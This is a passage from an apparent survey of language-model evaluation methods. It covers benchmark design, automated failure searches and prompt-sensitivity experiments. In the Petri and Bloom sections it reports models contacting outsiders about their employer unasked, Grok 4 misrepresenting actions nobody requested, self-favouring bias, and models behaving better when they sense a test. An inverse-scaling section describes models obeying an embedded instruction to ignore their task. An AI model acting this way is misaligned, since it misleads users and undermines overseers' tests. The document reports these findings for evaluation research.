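Some public claims about models are also hard to refute. One example is a 2022 report by Giannis Daras and Alexandros Dimakis that nonsense words had consistent meanings for DALL·E 2. They found the words in signs and speech bubbles in the model's own pictures. When they used one such phrase, "Apoploe vesrreaitais", as a prompt, they got pictures of birds. The claim that DALL·E 2 had a secret language spread widely online. Benjamin Hilton then tried the phrases, found that the results changed when he added other words to the prompt, and rejected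 the claim.

Holtzman and colleagues use this dispute to show how little such tests can settle. If a phrase stops producing birds, a supporter of the claim can reply that it must mean something else, or that other words in the vocabulary are more reliable. Each failed test is evidence against the proposed meaning of one phrase, but it doesn't settle whether the supposed vocabulary exists.

The claim can be tested if its supporters commit to predictions. They could collect 50 nonsense phrases from the model's images, look at a first batch of pictures for each, and assign every phrase to one of ten categories, such as birds or vegetables. They would then generate new pictures with the phrases in different sentences, and have people who don't know the predictions sort them into the same categories. If the categories are equally common, about five of the 50 phrases should match by chance. Forty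 matches would be strong evidence that the phrases have consistent meanings, while six would suggest that few of them do. A few could still be real "words", but that would be a much weaker claim than the one that spread online.

### What became of the old failures

Newer models answer many of the famous examples correctly. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander took prompts that Marcus had published as failures, tried them on newer models, and got sensible answers to most of them. Marcus replied that the models might have learned from the published examples and that similar mistakes were still easy to find. Evaluators need new variants of the prompts to settle this, because a model will pass the old ones whether its developer has fixed the underlying weakness or only those examples.

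By November 2025, leading models could count the r's in "strawberry". But Rabe and colleagues could still get wrong answers from versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by making small changes to the question, such as misspelling the word with an extra "r" or using a made-up word. They argue that developers had trained recent models on the original question. They selected these variants from a few attempts, so the examples show that the weakness had survived in those models but not how common the mistakes were.

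Larni and colleagues' larger test from October 2026 had mixed results for open models of up to about 32 billion parameters. With four solved examples in the prompt, Qwen3.5-27B gave the correct length of a word or random string 96% of the time. But when models had to copy the characters between two given positions in a long document, the best one succeeded less than 7% of the time.

Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, said in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* that the car wash question no longer worked because it was on Reddit and models had learned it. That may be true of some models, but when Opper put the same question to 50 models in a later poll, 36 of the 49 votes were for walking. Some of those models may have finished training before the question became famous.

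Li and colleagues' new variants are better evidence about the underlying weakness. They tested ten models, most of them in the versions companies offered in July 2026, on 100 new scenarios. One was whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car. On average, the models said "drive" only 46% of the time.

A correct answer to a new variant can still come from a crude rule. A model that has learned to say "drive" whenever a car wash comes up will pass the original test, but it will also tell people to drive 50 metres to buy a gift card there. Li and colleagues therefore wrote two versions of each scenario that differ by a word or two, so that the hidden requirement applies in only one of them. They measure a model's selectivity as

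S = P(cautious choice when the requirement applies) − P(cautious choice when it doesn't)

The cautious choice is the one that satisfies the requirement, such as driving. A model that always chooses driving scores 1 − 1 = 0, and a model that chooses it only when the task requires the car scores 1. The table shows results for four of the ten models and for the people who rated the scenarios.

| | Cautious when the requirement applies | Cautious when it doesn't | Selectivity |
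|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was right in all ten of Opper's repeated runs and has a perfect score in the first column. But it ranks fourth out of ten on selectivity because it sometimes follows requirements that don't exist. The human result is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues kept only scenarios on which most raters agreed.

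A model with high selectivity can still have the wider problem. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity but avoided only 14% of Wu and colleagues' traps. Li and colleagues are releasing their scenarios, so developers may train on these too, and anyone repeating the check on later models will need to write new pairs.

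## Organised searches for failures by people and by models

An organised search, unlike a collection of public posts, includes the attempts that found no failure. The organisers also decide in advance what counts as a failure and have someone check the results. People did the searching in the early projects, but language models now do much of it.

### Dynabench

Dynabench was a website where people tried to fool AI models. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) proposed it as a replacement for static benchmarks after models had saturated GLUE, a set of language tests, within a year. Each round had four steps.

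1. The organisers chose one or more of the best available models as the target.
2. An annotator wrote an input meant to fool the target and saw its answer immediately.
3. If the target got it wrong, other people checked that the annotator's own answer was right.
4. The organisers added the new examples to the training data, trained a stronger target and started the next round.

One task had the same format as SNLI. The annotator received a passage and a label, such as "definitely false", and had to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. Models that scored above 90% on SNLI scored at most 50% on the examples from the second and third rounds.

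| Task | Rounds | Examples | Confirmed model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis | 4 | 170,294 | 33% |
| Answering questions about a passage | 2 | 36,406 | 34% |
| Positive, negative or neutral text | 3 | 19,975 | 35% |
| Hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 44% |

The models are long out of date, and the percentages aren't comparable across tasks because the targets and instructions differed. The changes between rounds are more informative. In the hate speech project, trained analysts tried to write statements that the model would wrongly classify as hateful or harmless. They fooled it less often as the rounds went on, and the last model scored 94% on a separate set of diagnostic tests. Without those tests, the analysts' falling success rate could have meant only that the model had learned to resist this small team's tricks.

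Failures also became more expensive to find. In the later rounds of the premise-and-hypothesis task, fewer than one in ten attempts by crowd workers produced a confirmed error. An example from these rounds cost about $1.00 on average to write and check, compared with $0.50 for SNLI. Kiela and colleagues argued that the higher price could still be worth paying if the examples stayed difficult for longer, but admitted that they could not account for future models that were not used in the search.

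### How soon the rounds stop helping

In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) work out mathematically what such a process can achieve. They assume that model builders always reach an error rate of at most ε on the current dataset, and that annotators can find everything the latest model gets wrong. Each new dataset gives equal weight to the original data and to each past model's errors. At the end, all the models vote on each answer.

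If ε = 1% and there are 10,000 representative inputs, the first model gets at most 100 of them wrong. These errors make up half of the second dataset by weight. The second model's error rate on the whole dataset is at most 1%, so it can't exceed 2% on either half. The second model therefore repeats at most 2 of the first model's errors and makes at most 200 errors on the 10,000 inputs.

The third dataset has three equal parts, so the third model's error rate is at most 3% on each. The third model therefore repeats at most 3 of the first model's 100 errors and 6 of the second's 200. A majority vote is wrong only when at least two models are, which happens on at most 2 + 3 + 6 = 11 of the 10,000 inputs. Three rounds have reduced the upper limit on the error rate from 1% to 0.11%. In general, the new limit is proportional to ε².

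More rounds may not help, because each past model's errors then make up a smaller part of the dataset. By the 20th round there are 20 parts, and a model with an overall error rate of 1% could be wrong on 20% of any one of them, so it can lose what earlier models had learned. Shirali and colleagues prove that in the worst case, the error of the vote stays at or above ε²/8 however many rounds are run.

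For ε = 1%, that is one error in 80,000 inputs, which would satisfy most people, but the simulations are more discouraging. Shirali and colleagues ran the process many times on SNLI and on a set of small images, using only items that a model had already classified correctly, so zero error was possible. The vote still never reached it, and runs that started badly tended to stay bad.

Wrong labels cause a more practical problem, as they do when designers keep only the questions that a current model fails. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 inputs have labels chosen at random from two options. Even a good model will disagree with about 150 of those labels. If it also makes 100 real mistakes, about 60% of the "failures" that annotators collect will be mislabelled inputs, and the next model will train on them.

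Organisers can reduce the error further by adding a second layer. They run the three-round process three times, each time adding the errors of the earlier votes to the starting data, and then take a vote among the three results. This lowers the error to a limit proportional to ε³ but requires nine rounds of annotation, which have to happen one after another because teams working separately might find the same weaknesses. A third layer would require 27 rounds, and Shirali and colleagues knew of no project that had run more than 20.

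All of this concerns whether training on the data improves models. An evaluator who only wants to find failures in a finished model can keep searching after those improvements stall.

### A prize for tasks on which larger models do worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize asked the public for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report in *Inverse Scaling* that it drew 99 submissions over two rounds. Eleven submissions won third prizes of $5,000. Nobody won a second prize or the grand prize of $100,000, mainly because no task convincingly showed that the failure would have serious consequences in practice.

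Entrants tested their tasks on GPT-3 models. The organisers then ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, to rule out any that depended on a quirk of GPT-3. They also had people answer a sample of questions from each winning task, because a set of easy questions with the answers reversed would make larger models look worse. People agreed with the answer key at least 98% of the time.

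In one winning task, the model must complete a quote that starts with "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy". Larger models were more likely to choose the incorrect "fonder". Another task gives ten solved examples about whether a person was right to accept a bet, and in all of them the good bets win and the bad bets lose. The final question describes a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, which happens to win. The person was wrong to accept it, because it loses $46.70 on average. Small models answered more or less at random, while many larger ones followed the misleading pattern in the examples and said the person was right.

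Some of the trends reversed in even larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM, whose largest version had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance still fell on four of the eleven tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one.

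Wei and colleagues suggest that these tasks contain an easier task that leads to the wrong answer, such as judging a bet by its result. They propose that small models can do neither task, medium-sized ones do the easier one, and the largest do the real one. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits GPT-4's perfect score on the betting task. However, GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model on the quotes, and PaLM's largest version was still no better than its smallest on several of the tasks where PaLM recovered.

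In another winning task, results improved with model size at first, then got worse. Models had to capitalise a series of sentences, including one that told them to ignore their instructions and do something else, and results fell as models became capable enough to follow that unwanted instruction. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that even the direction of a trend in smaller models may not hold in larger ones.

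Researchers have continued to look for such cases. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which accuracy falls as models reason for longer. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems in existing benchmarks on which larger models, with up to 405 billion parameters, do worse than smaller ones. The average effect on these problems is very large, partly because the researchers chose problems that showed it. Among many hundreds of questions, larger models will do worse on some by chance.

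### AutoBencher

In *AutoBencher*, Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to search for failures. Their program looks for topics that people care about, that are difficult for models, and on which models rank differently than usual. For a subject such as history, it works as follows.

1. GPT-4 proposes five topics. After the first round, its prompt also lists the earlier topics and how well the tested model did on each, and asks for topics that will lower its accuracy.
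2. The program discards topics whose Wikipedia article has fewer than 500,000 views, which keeps out obscure trivia.
3. For each remaining topic, GPT-4 receives relevant Wikipedia articles and writes 50 questions with answers.
4. The tested model answers without seeing the articles, and the program records its accuracy.
5. After eight rounds, the program compares many models on all the topics, of which there can be up to 40, and gives each topic a score. GPT-4 then writes a larger set of questions on the winner.

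For mathematics, GPT-4 writes code that calculates the answers. The articles and the code let it set questions that it might be unable to answer without them. A full run cost about $15.

The score for a topic is

score = novelty + difficulty + 10 × separation

Difficulty is the error rate of the best model. Separation is the average distance between the models' accuracies and their mean. To measure novelty, the program predicts each model's accuracy from its results on existing benchmarks, calculates the rank correlation between the predicted and actual accuracies, and subtracts it from 1.

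Suppose that older benchmarks predict the order A, B, C, D for four models. Here are their accuracies on two topics:

| | A | B | C | D | Novelty | Difficulty | Separation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic 1 | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Topic 2 | 40% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.5 |

The two topics are equally difficult and separate the models equally well. Topic 2 is the better choice because the model that usually ranks first ranks last on it.

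The program found real cases like this. Google's Gemini Pro ranked 6th on average on existing economics tests but 16th on Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. OpenChat-3.5, a much smaller model, rose from 8th to 2nd. Telling GPT-4 how the tested model had done on earlier topics also helped it find harder ones. On history, the best model's error rate was 10% on existing tests, 26% on topics chosen without this feedback and 44% on topics chosen with it.

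Some of the surprise may be due to chance. With 50 questions per topic, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so models of similar ability will often swap places in the ranking. A program that picks the most unusual of 40 rankings will tend to pick one that chance has exaggerated. The larger set of new questions at the end gives a fairer estimate.

A program that rewards difficulty also favours badly written questions. Human checkers judged 5% of the answers to be wrong, similar to the rate in tests written by people, but a question can be confusing even if its answer is correct. One example from Li and colleagues asks for the ratio of two forms of carbon in "buried sedimentary organic matter below normal", and the expected answer is "2.0 to 2.5% below normal". The question was presumably meant to ask how far the ratio had fallen, and a model could know this and still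 get the question wrong.

### Automated Capability Discovery

AutoBencher varies the topic but not the kind of task, which is always a question with a short answer. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) let one model, called the scientist, invent new kinds of task for another. The scientist receives a random selection of earlier tasks and writes a new one as a short program, including instructions and a scoring method. It can adjust the task's difficulty based on the tested model's results, and it discards the task if it is too similar to existing ones.

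In one search, GPT-4o both proposed tasks and tried to solve them. Its 5,000 attempts to propose a task produced 1,330 sufficiently different ones, at about 10 cents each. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues, but when it had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", it failed to replace "dog". At the end of the search, about 20% of new proposals were still different enough to keep, so there were more tasks to find.

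With Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the scientist, the search produced 2,873 tasks for the same GPT-4o, many of them more unusual, such as designing a language for an underwater species that communicates by echolocation. The list of failures therefore depends partly on which model generated the tasks, and Lu and colleagues recommend using several.

A program can check tasks with one correct answer, but GPT-4o judged the open-ended ones. People considered 92% of the tasks valid and mostly agreed with the automatic scores, with an F1 score of 0.86 (1 is perfect, and both false passes and false failures lower it). The automatic scoring was slightly too generous, and it was less reliable on very difficult tasks, where evaluators most need help.

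Even one of the printed successes is doubtful. GPT-4o had to identify a solid from three views and described it as a pyramid with a height of 3 units and a total height of 5. A pyramid can't have both. The task also seems faulty, because the front view implies a height of 7 and the side view gives 5.

Tests are now cheap to generate but still difficult to check. *BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, October 2026) reported that AI agents could build working software-engineering tests from a written description, taking 36 minutes and costing $0.79 each on average. The program confirms that each test runs, but whether it measures what was described still needs checking.

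### Petri and Bloom

Some behaviours appear only in long conversations or when a model can use tools. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 to search for these. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language. An "auditor" model plays the user, invents emails and other documents, and simulates the results of the tested model's actions. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A "judge" model then scores the transcript for traits such as deception and flattery.

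One search found models that reported their employer's wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. Some tried to do this even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that the models may have been following a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a larger comparison from January 2026, with 181 situations, two auditors and three judges. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results overall. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, often by doing something nobody had asked for and then misrepresenting it when questioned. Anthropic built both the test and Claude Opus 4.5, which is a reason for caution, although one auditor and two of the judges came from OpenAI and Google. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri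 AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and behave better when they do. To reduce this, Anthropic rewrote the test situations and added a filter that makes the auditor revise implausible messages. The two changes cut signs of test-awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. But they also made opportunities for misconduct less obvious. Some models apparently failed to notice these opportunities, so a low score may mean that a model missed its chance to misbehave. Anthropic has since released an add-on that runs the tests with a model's real system prompt and surrounding software.

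Petri explores many behaviours, while *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures one that a researcher has chosen. Bloom has four stages: one model studies the description of the behaviour, another writes scenarios that might bring it out, a third plays the user and simulates any tools, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

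Bloom's developers used it to compare 16 models on four behaviours, including sabotage and bias in their own favour. In a separate test of four Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 favoured itself least, which matched an earlier evaluation by Anthropic. Sonnet 4 was less biased when given more time to reason, mostly because it more often identified the conflict of interest and refused to judge its own option.

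Nobody knows the true rate of such behaviour, so the developers also tested Bloom on models with secret instructions to behave oddly. It distinguished nine out of ten of these from the ordinary versions. The tenth had instructions to promote itself, and the ordinary model did this about as often. The results again depended on which model ran the search. One secret instruction made a model increasingly peppy. When GPT-5 played the user, the average scores of the peppy and ordinary models differed by only 1 point, compared with about 6 when other models played the user.

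The best judge's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with human scores, but on only 40 transcripts. When a behaviour is rare, even a good judge's flags can be mostly false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 transcripts show the behaviour, a judge that catches 18 of them but also flags 3% of the other 980 will report 47 cases, 29 of them false alarms. People would need to read the flagged transcripts before trusting the total.

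### Other models and ordinary use

A failure found in one model may not occur in another. Lu and colleagues gave Llama3-8B the tasks they had used to test GPT-4o, a much larger model, and Llama did worse on most kinds of task. This was a reasonable way to compare the two, but the tasks had been adjusted to GPT-4o's abilities. A new search aimed at Llama found simpler failures, including an endless loop on a logic puzzle.

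This matters more in some cases than in others. Kiela and colleagues saw no dramatic differences between models on the premise-and-hypothesis examples, but Shirali and colleagues cite research in which datasets filtered against a model were biased, or saturated faster than ordinary ones. The Inverse Scaling Prize took the sensible precaution of testing every finding on models that the searchers could not use. Such tests can show that a failure is common to the models of the day, though PaLM's results show that the failure may not last.

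A search also can't show how often a failure happens in ordinary use, because the searchers choose inputs likely to cause it. Anthropic warns that Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models, since a score's absolute size depends on how many of the test situations could bring out the behaviour, which is largely arbitrary.

Suppose a model encourages a user's delusions in 30% of the scenarios that Bloom wrote to test for this. If one in 10,000 real conversations resembles these scenarios, and the model behaves the same way in both, it will encourage delusions in 3 of every 100,000 conversations. If one in 100 resembles them, it will do so in 300 of every 100,000. Bloom's tests give the 30%, but estimating how common such conversations are requires a sample of real ones. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model is capable of some serious harm doesn't need that estimate, because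 a single confirmed case is enough.

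## Prompt experiments that change one thing at a time

An input that makes a model fail usually differs from ordinary inputs in several ways, any of which could be the cause. To find out which, an evaluator can keep the task the same, change one feature of the prompt and compare the outputs. Yoon and colleagues added "not" to questions, and Li and colleagues used pairs of everyday scenarios that differ by a word or two.

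One such comparison proves little. If a model gets a question right and then gets it wrong after someone adds "please", the cause could be politeness, a quirk of that sentence or chance. Experimenters therefore use many questions and more than one wording, and they run each prompt repeatedly if the model's output is partly random. They should also write down their predictions before running the experiment, because someone who checks 40 features of a prompt afterwards will find, on average, about two that seem to matter at the usual 5% threshold, even if none does.

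It also helps to look at which answers changed. Suppose a model's score on 100 questions falls from 70 to 62 when the prompt changes. If the model lost nine correct answers and gained one, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. If it lost 24 and gained 16, chance would do so more than a quarter of the time. In that case, the new prompt may have no effect on the average score, even though 40 answers changed.

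### The cipher experiments

In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft explored an early version of GPT-4 and found that it could, for example, write a small 3D game from scratch and compose stories with hidden messages. Later that year, McCoy, Yao and colleagues started from predictions instead in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). Because language models learn mainly by predicting internet text, they expected GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to do better on tasks that are common online than on equally simple rare ones, and better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text. They expected the probability of the input to matter less.

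Most of the eleven tasks have a simple procedure that always gives the right answer, so probability should be irrelevant. One was the shift cipher, which moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, with A following Z. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!", and moving each letter back 13 places recovers the message. A person who can decode one shift can decode all 25.

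GPT-4 could not do this when McCoy and colleagues told it the shift, showed it an example and asked it to decode 100 ordinary sentences at each setting.

| Shift | Sentences decoded correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 13 | 51% |
| Any other | Under 3% |

The three shifts that worked are the most common ones online. People use 13 to hide spoilers, Julius Caesar used 3, and 1 is the obvious choice for explaining the cipher. Accuracy didn't follow frequency exactly, because GPT-4 did better with 1 and 3 than with 13, which is by far the most common in the web text that McCoy and colleagues searched. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of documents.

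Encoding and decoding are the same operation in this cipher, because moving a letter forward 13 places in a 26-letter alphabet gives the same result as moving it back 13. GPT-4 nevertheless decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly and encoded only 21%. Decoding produces English, while encoding produces strings such as "Fgnl urer!", which are probably rare in the web text used to train the model.

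McCoy and colleagues also varied the answer while keeping the direction and shift fixed. They replaced some words in the sentences with unlikely ones of the same length, then shuffled the words. GPT-4's decoding accuracy fell from 51% on the original sentences to 13% on the shuffled ones.

Bayes' rule explains why they expected this:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

The first term on the right measures how well an answer fits the coded text, and the second measures how likely the answer is in general. For a perfect decoder, only one answer fits, so the second term has no effect. For an imperfect decoder, other answers also fit to some degree, so the second term can change the result. In one test, the correct sentence was about the need to collaborate with "otters", and GPT-4 wrote "others". Suppose its estimate of the fit was 0.9 for "otters" and 0.02 for "others", but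 "others" was 200 times as likely in that sentence. The products are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and 0.02 × 200 = 4, so the wrong word gets the higher score. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should look as if the models did this calculation, not that they actually do it. GPT-4 could hardly decode text with a shift of 10, and it sometimes produced famous quotations instead, including the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

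Other tests checked rival explanations. GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order correctly 80% of the time and into reverse order 32% of the time. The gap probably doesn't arise because reverse order is harder, since GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in ascending order (82%) and descending order (80%), which are mentioned with similar frequency in web text. Poor spelling is also an unlikely cause, even though models read tokens instead of letters, because GPT-4 could spell 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words. The predictions were also falsifiable, and one partly failed. The probability of the input had little effect on most tasks, and in two of the four counting tests the effect was slightly in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

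The two papers are less closely connected than Holtzman and Tan suggest when they present them as exploration followed by a check. McCoy and colleagues did not retest the game or the stories, and they used a later version of GPT-4, so their results don't refute those findings. The results do show how a few impressive examples can mislead. Anyone trying out ciphers, including most benchmark authors, would probably choose a famous shift and a normal sentence, and GPT-4 did best under those conditions.

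### Later models and the same ciphers

McCoy and colleagues had asked for answers without reasoning. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-4 decode seven-letter words one letter at a time, which raised its average accuracy across all shifts from near zero to 32%. They then replaced each letter with its position in the alphabet, and GPT-4 was almost always right. GPT-4 could therefore do the arithmetic, and something about working with letters caused the errors.

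GPT-4's errors gave clues about its method. Accuracy fell as the shift grew, which makes sense if GPT-4 moved each letter one place at a time, with a small risk of error at each step. With a 1% risk per step, a seven-letter word would come out right 0.99³⁵ ≈ 70% of the time at a shift of 5, and 0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 49% at a shift of 10. But accuracy rose again between shifts of 20 and 25. This suggests that GPT-4 sometimes moved letters forward, since going back 25 places is the same as going forward one. If it took the shorter direction, a shift of 13 would need the most steps and should be the hardest. Yet accuracy jumped there, presumably because GPT-4 had seen so many examples of that shift.

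OpenAI's o1 was a harder test of the original explanation, because OpenAI had trained it to reason as well as to predict text. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the experiments on a preview version of o1. The model scored much higher, but it still did better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text than when it was an unlikely one.

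| Model and task | Least likely answers | Most likely answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, sentences without reasoning | 13% | 51% |
| GPT-4, single words with chain of thought | 26% | 70% |
| o1-preview, sentences | 47% | 92% |

The effect of familiar shifts was harder to see in o1. It decoded ordinary sentences about equally well with shifts of 13 and 12, which might mean that familiarity no longer mattered or that the test had become too easy to show its effect. When McCoy and colleagues used less likely sentences, o1 decoded a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12. It also used far more hidden reasoning tokens for a shift of 12, even where accuracy was nearly the same.

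The newest scores come from *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026), which tested models on all 25 shifts. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, decoded 98.4% of the words, compared with 80% for GPT-4o and 44% for Llama 3.1 405B. But all the words came from the most likely of Prabhakar and colleagues' five groups, which left out the harder cases, so these scores don't establish whether the gap has closed. A model that can run code could avoid the problem altogether, because a few lines of Python will decode any shift.

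A replication can also go wrong if it changes two things at once. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, proposed ciphers as a test that models can't memorise, because anyone can generate new texts. GPT-4o's results on 25 texts of each kind were as follows.

| | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding English words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Decoding nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |
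| Encoding English words | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Encoding nonsense words | 4% | 0% | 4% |

GPT-4o wrote out its steps only when decoding, so the reasoning, rather than the direction, may be why decoding again looks easier. The more informative comparison is in the bottom two rows, where GPT-4o correctly encoded 64% of the English texts but only 4% of the nonsense ones at a shift of 3. The probability of the answer can hardly explain this gap, because encoding turns both kinds of word into gibberish. Musawi and Lu suspect that GPT-4o had memorised the coded forms of some common words, which would explain why English texts had no such advantage at the rarer shifts.

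*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a design that removes the correct answer. The model receives random letters and has to name the shift that produced them. Every shift is equally plausible, so a consistent preference for one must come from the model.

*FreqBLiMP* (2026) applies the same idea to grammar, keeping a grammatical rule fixed and swapping in rarer words. On one type of passive sentence, six models' average accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 91% with common words to 76% with the rarest. For another construction, the effect of rare words depended on how the researchers tested the models. Accuracy fell from 89% to 76% on the yes-or-no questions but rose slightly, from 86% to 89%, when the researchers inferred the models' preferences from the probabilities they assigned.

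### Changes that should make no difference

In the cipher experiments, the answer changed along with the prompt. Other experiments change only details that a careful reader would ignore. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues varied the separators, capital letters and spacing in prompts. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reports that they found gaps of up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning. Because that figure is a maximum, it shows how bad the problem could get with the models of the time but is little guide to the gap for a typical prompt.

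*Embers of Autoregression* contains a similar experiment with multiplication. GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46% of the time when the prompt gave them in digits, 39% when it spelled them out in words, and 17% when the words were in alternating capitals, as in "tWo HuNdReD". In another test, models had to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32. They did better if the prompt first mentioned that this converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. McCoy and colleagues found that an uninformative opening sentence, "In this task, you must return an answer based on an input", also helped. Without this control, they would have credited the whole improvement to the mention of temperature.

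For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned grade-school maths problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. Models scored lower when only the numbers changed. In a separate test, the researchers added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis from the total. Accuracy fell by up to 65%. Adding the irrelevant clause is the cleaner experiment, because changing the numbers can also make the arithmetic harder.

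*Static Benchmarks Are Broken*, a position paper, says that scores on MMLU and GSM8K drop sharply when someone reorders the options, rephrases the questions or adds distracting text. It argues that evaluators should therefore generate new items for every test. New items would prevent models from memorising answers, but they would still need some wording and format, so a score could depend on those choices as much as before.

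The effect of a given wording is also hard to predict. Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023), in *The language of prompting*, wrote 550 prompts by hand, changing one grammatical feature at a time, such as tense or mood. Simple and common phrasing often didn't work best, although they had expected it to. When they asked the model OPT 30B whether short film reviews were positive, it averaged 82% with questions beginning "May you find" and 66% with "Might you find". On a second set of film reviews, "might" did slightly better, so picking the better wording on the first set would not have helped on the second.

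### Politeness and the standard for a pass

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, measured how much a result depends on repetition. They put each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond to GPT-4o and a smaller version of it 100 times per prompt. They used three separate standards for passing a question, which required the model to be right in all 100 runs, in at least 90, or in at least 51. The table gives GPT-4o's approximate results.

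| Prompt | All 100 runs | At least 90 | At least 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a required answer format | 30% | 36% | 47% |
| No required format | 22% | 30% | 46% |
| "Please answer the following question" | 24% | 31% | 45% |
| "I order you to answer the following question" | 22% | 33% | 49% |

Changing the standard for counting a question as correct moved the score by at least 17 points, while switching between a polite request and an order moved it by at most four. Meincke and colleagues note that under the strictest standard, which requires a correct answer in all 100 runs, GPT-4o did not significantly beat random guessing. That comparison holds only if the guesser picks one answer per question and repeats it in every run, which would score 25%. A guesser who picked again in each run would have almost no chance of being right all 100 times.

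Politeness had large effects on individual questions, but they cancelled out in the average. GPT-4o's success rates with the polite and commanding prompts differed by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 in the other direction on another. Meincke and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons, but gaps this large in 100 runs are far beyond what chance would produce, even among 198 questions. Nobody has explained why "please" changes the success rate on a particular question.

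Sadrieh found a similar pattern with a different method. He trained and tested four models on many phrasings and split the variation in their results on each example by source. On average, 54% came from the interaction between phrasing and example. A single phrasing was rarely the best or the worst for all examples. The search for one ideal prompt therefore looks rather hopeless, and users can learn little from a stable average about whether rewording their own question would change the answer.

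### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Some of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring rather than the models. In one of Chen and colleagues' cipher tests, o3-mini's score at the highest reasoning setting fell from 98.4% to 24.6% when it was prompted to identify a strategy before solving the problem. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the format of its answers, which suggests that the model often decoded the word but didn't present it as the scoring required.

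In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of each prompt. Open models are usually scored on multiple-choice questions by which option they assign the highest probability, regardless of what they write. Under this method, Gemma 2's accuracy on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model answered freely and another model judged whether the answer was correct, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The ranking of four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between prompts rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

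Leidinger and colleagues had used probabilities in a similar way, so the gap they found between "may" and "might" could be partly an effect of scoring. But a judge isn't always necessary, as Hua and colleagues found little sensitivity on a set of competition maths problems even with automatic scoring, because the program could recognise different ways of writing the same answer.

The paper's human ratings show that some prompt sensitivity is real, although its title suggests that it may be mostly an artefact. People checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. For the other 27%, whether the model was right depended on the wording of the prompt, even with people doing the scoring. On GPQA Diamond, which was hard for the models, that share rose to 48%. Better scoring removes much of the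 variation in the averages, but not these changes in the answers to individual questions.

### Whether mastery brings stability

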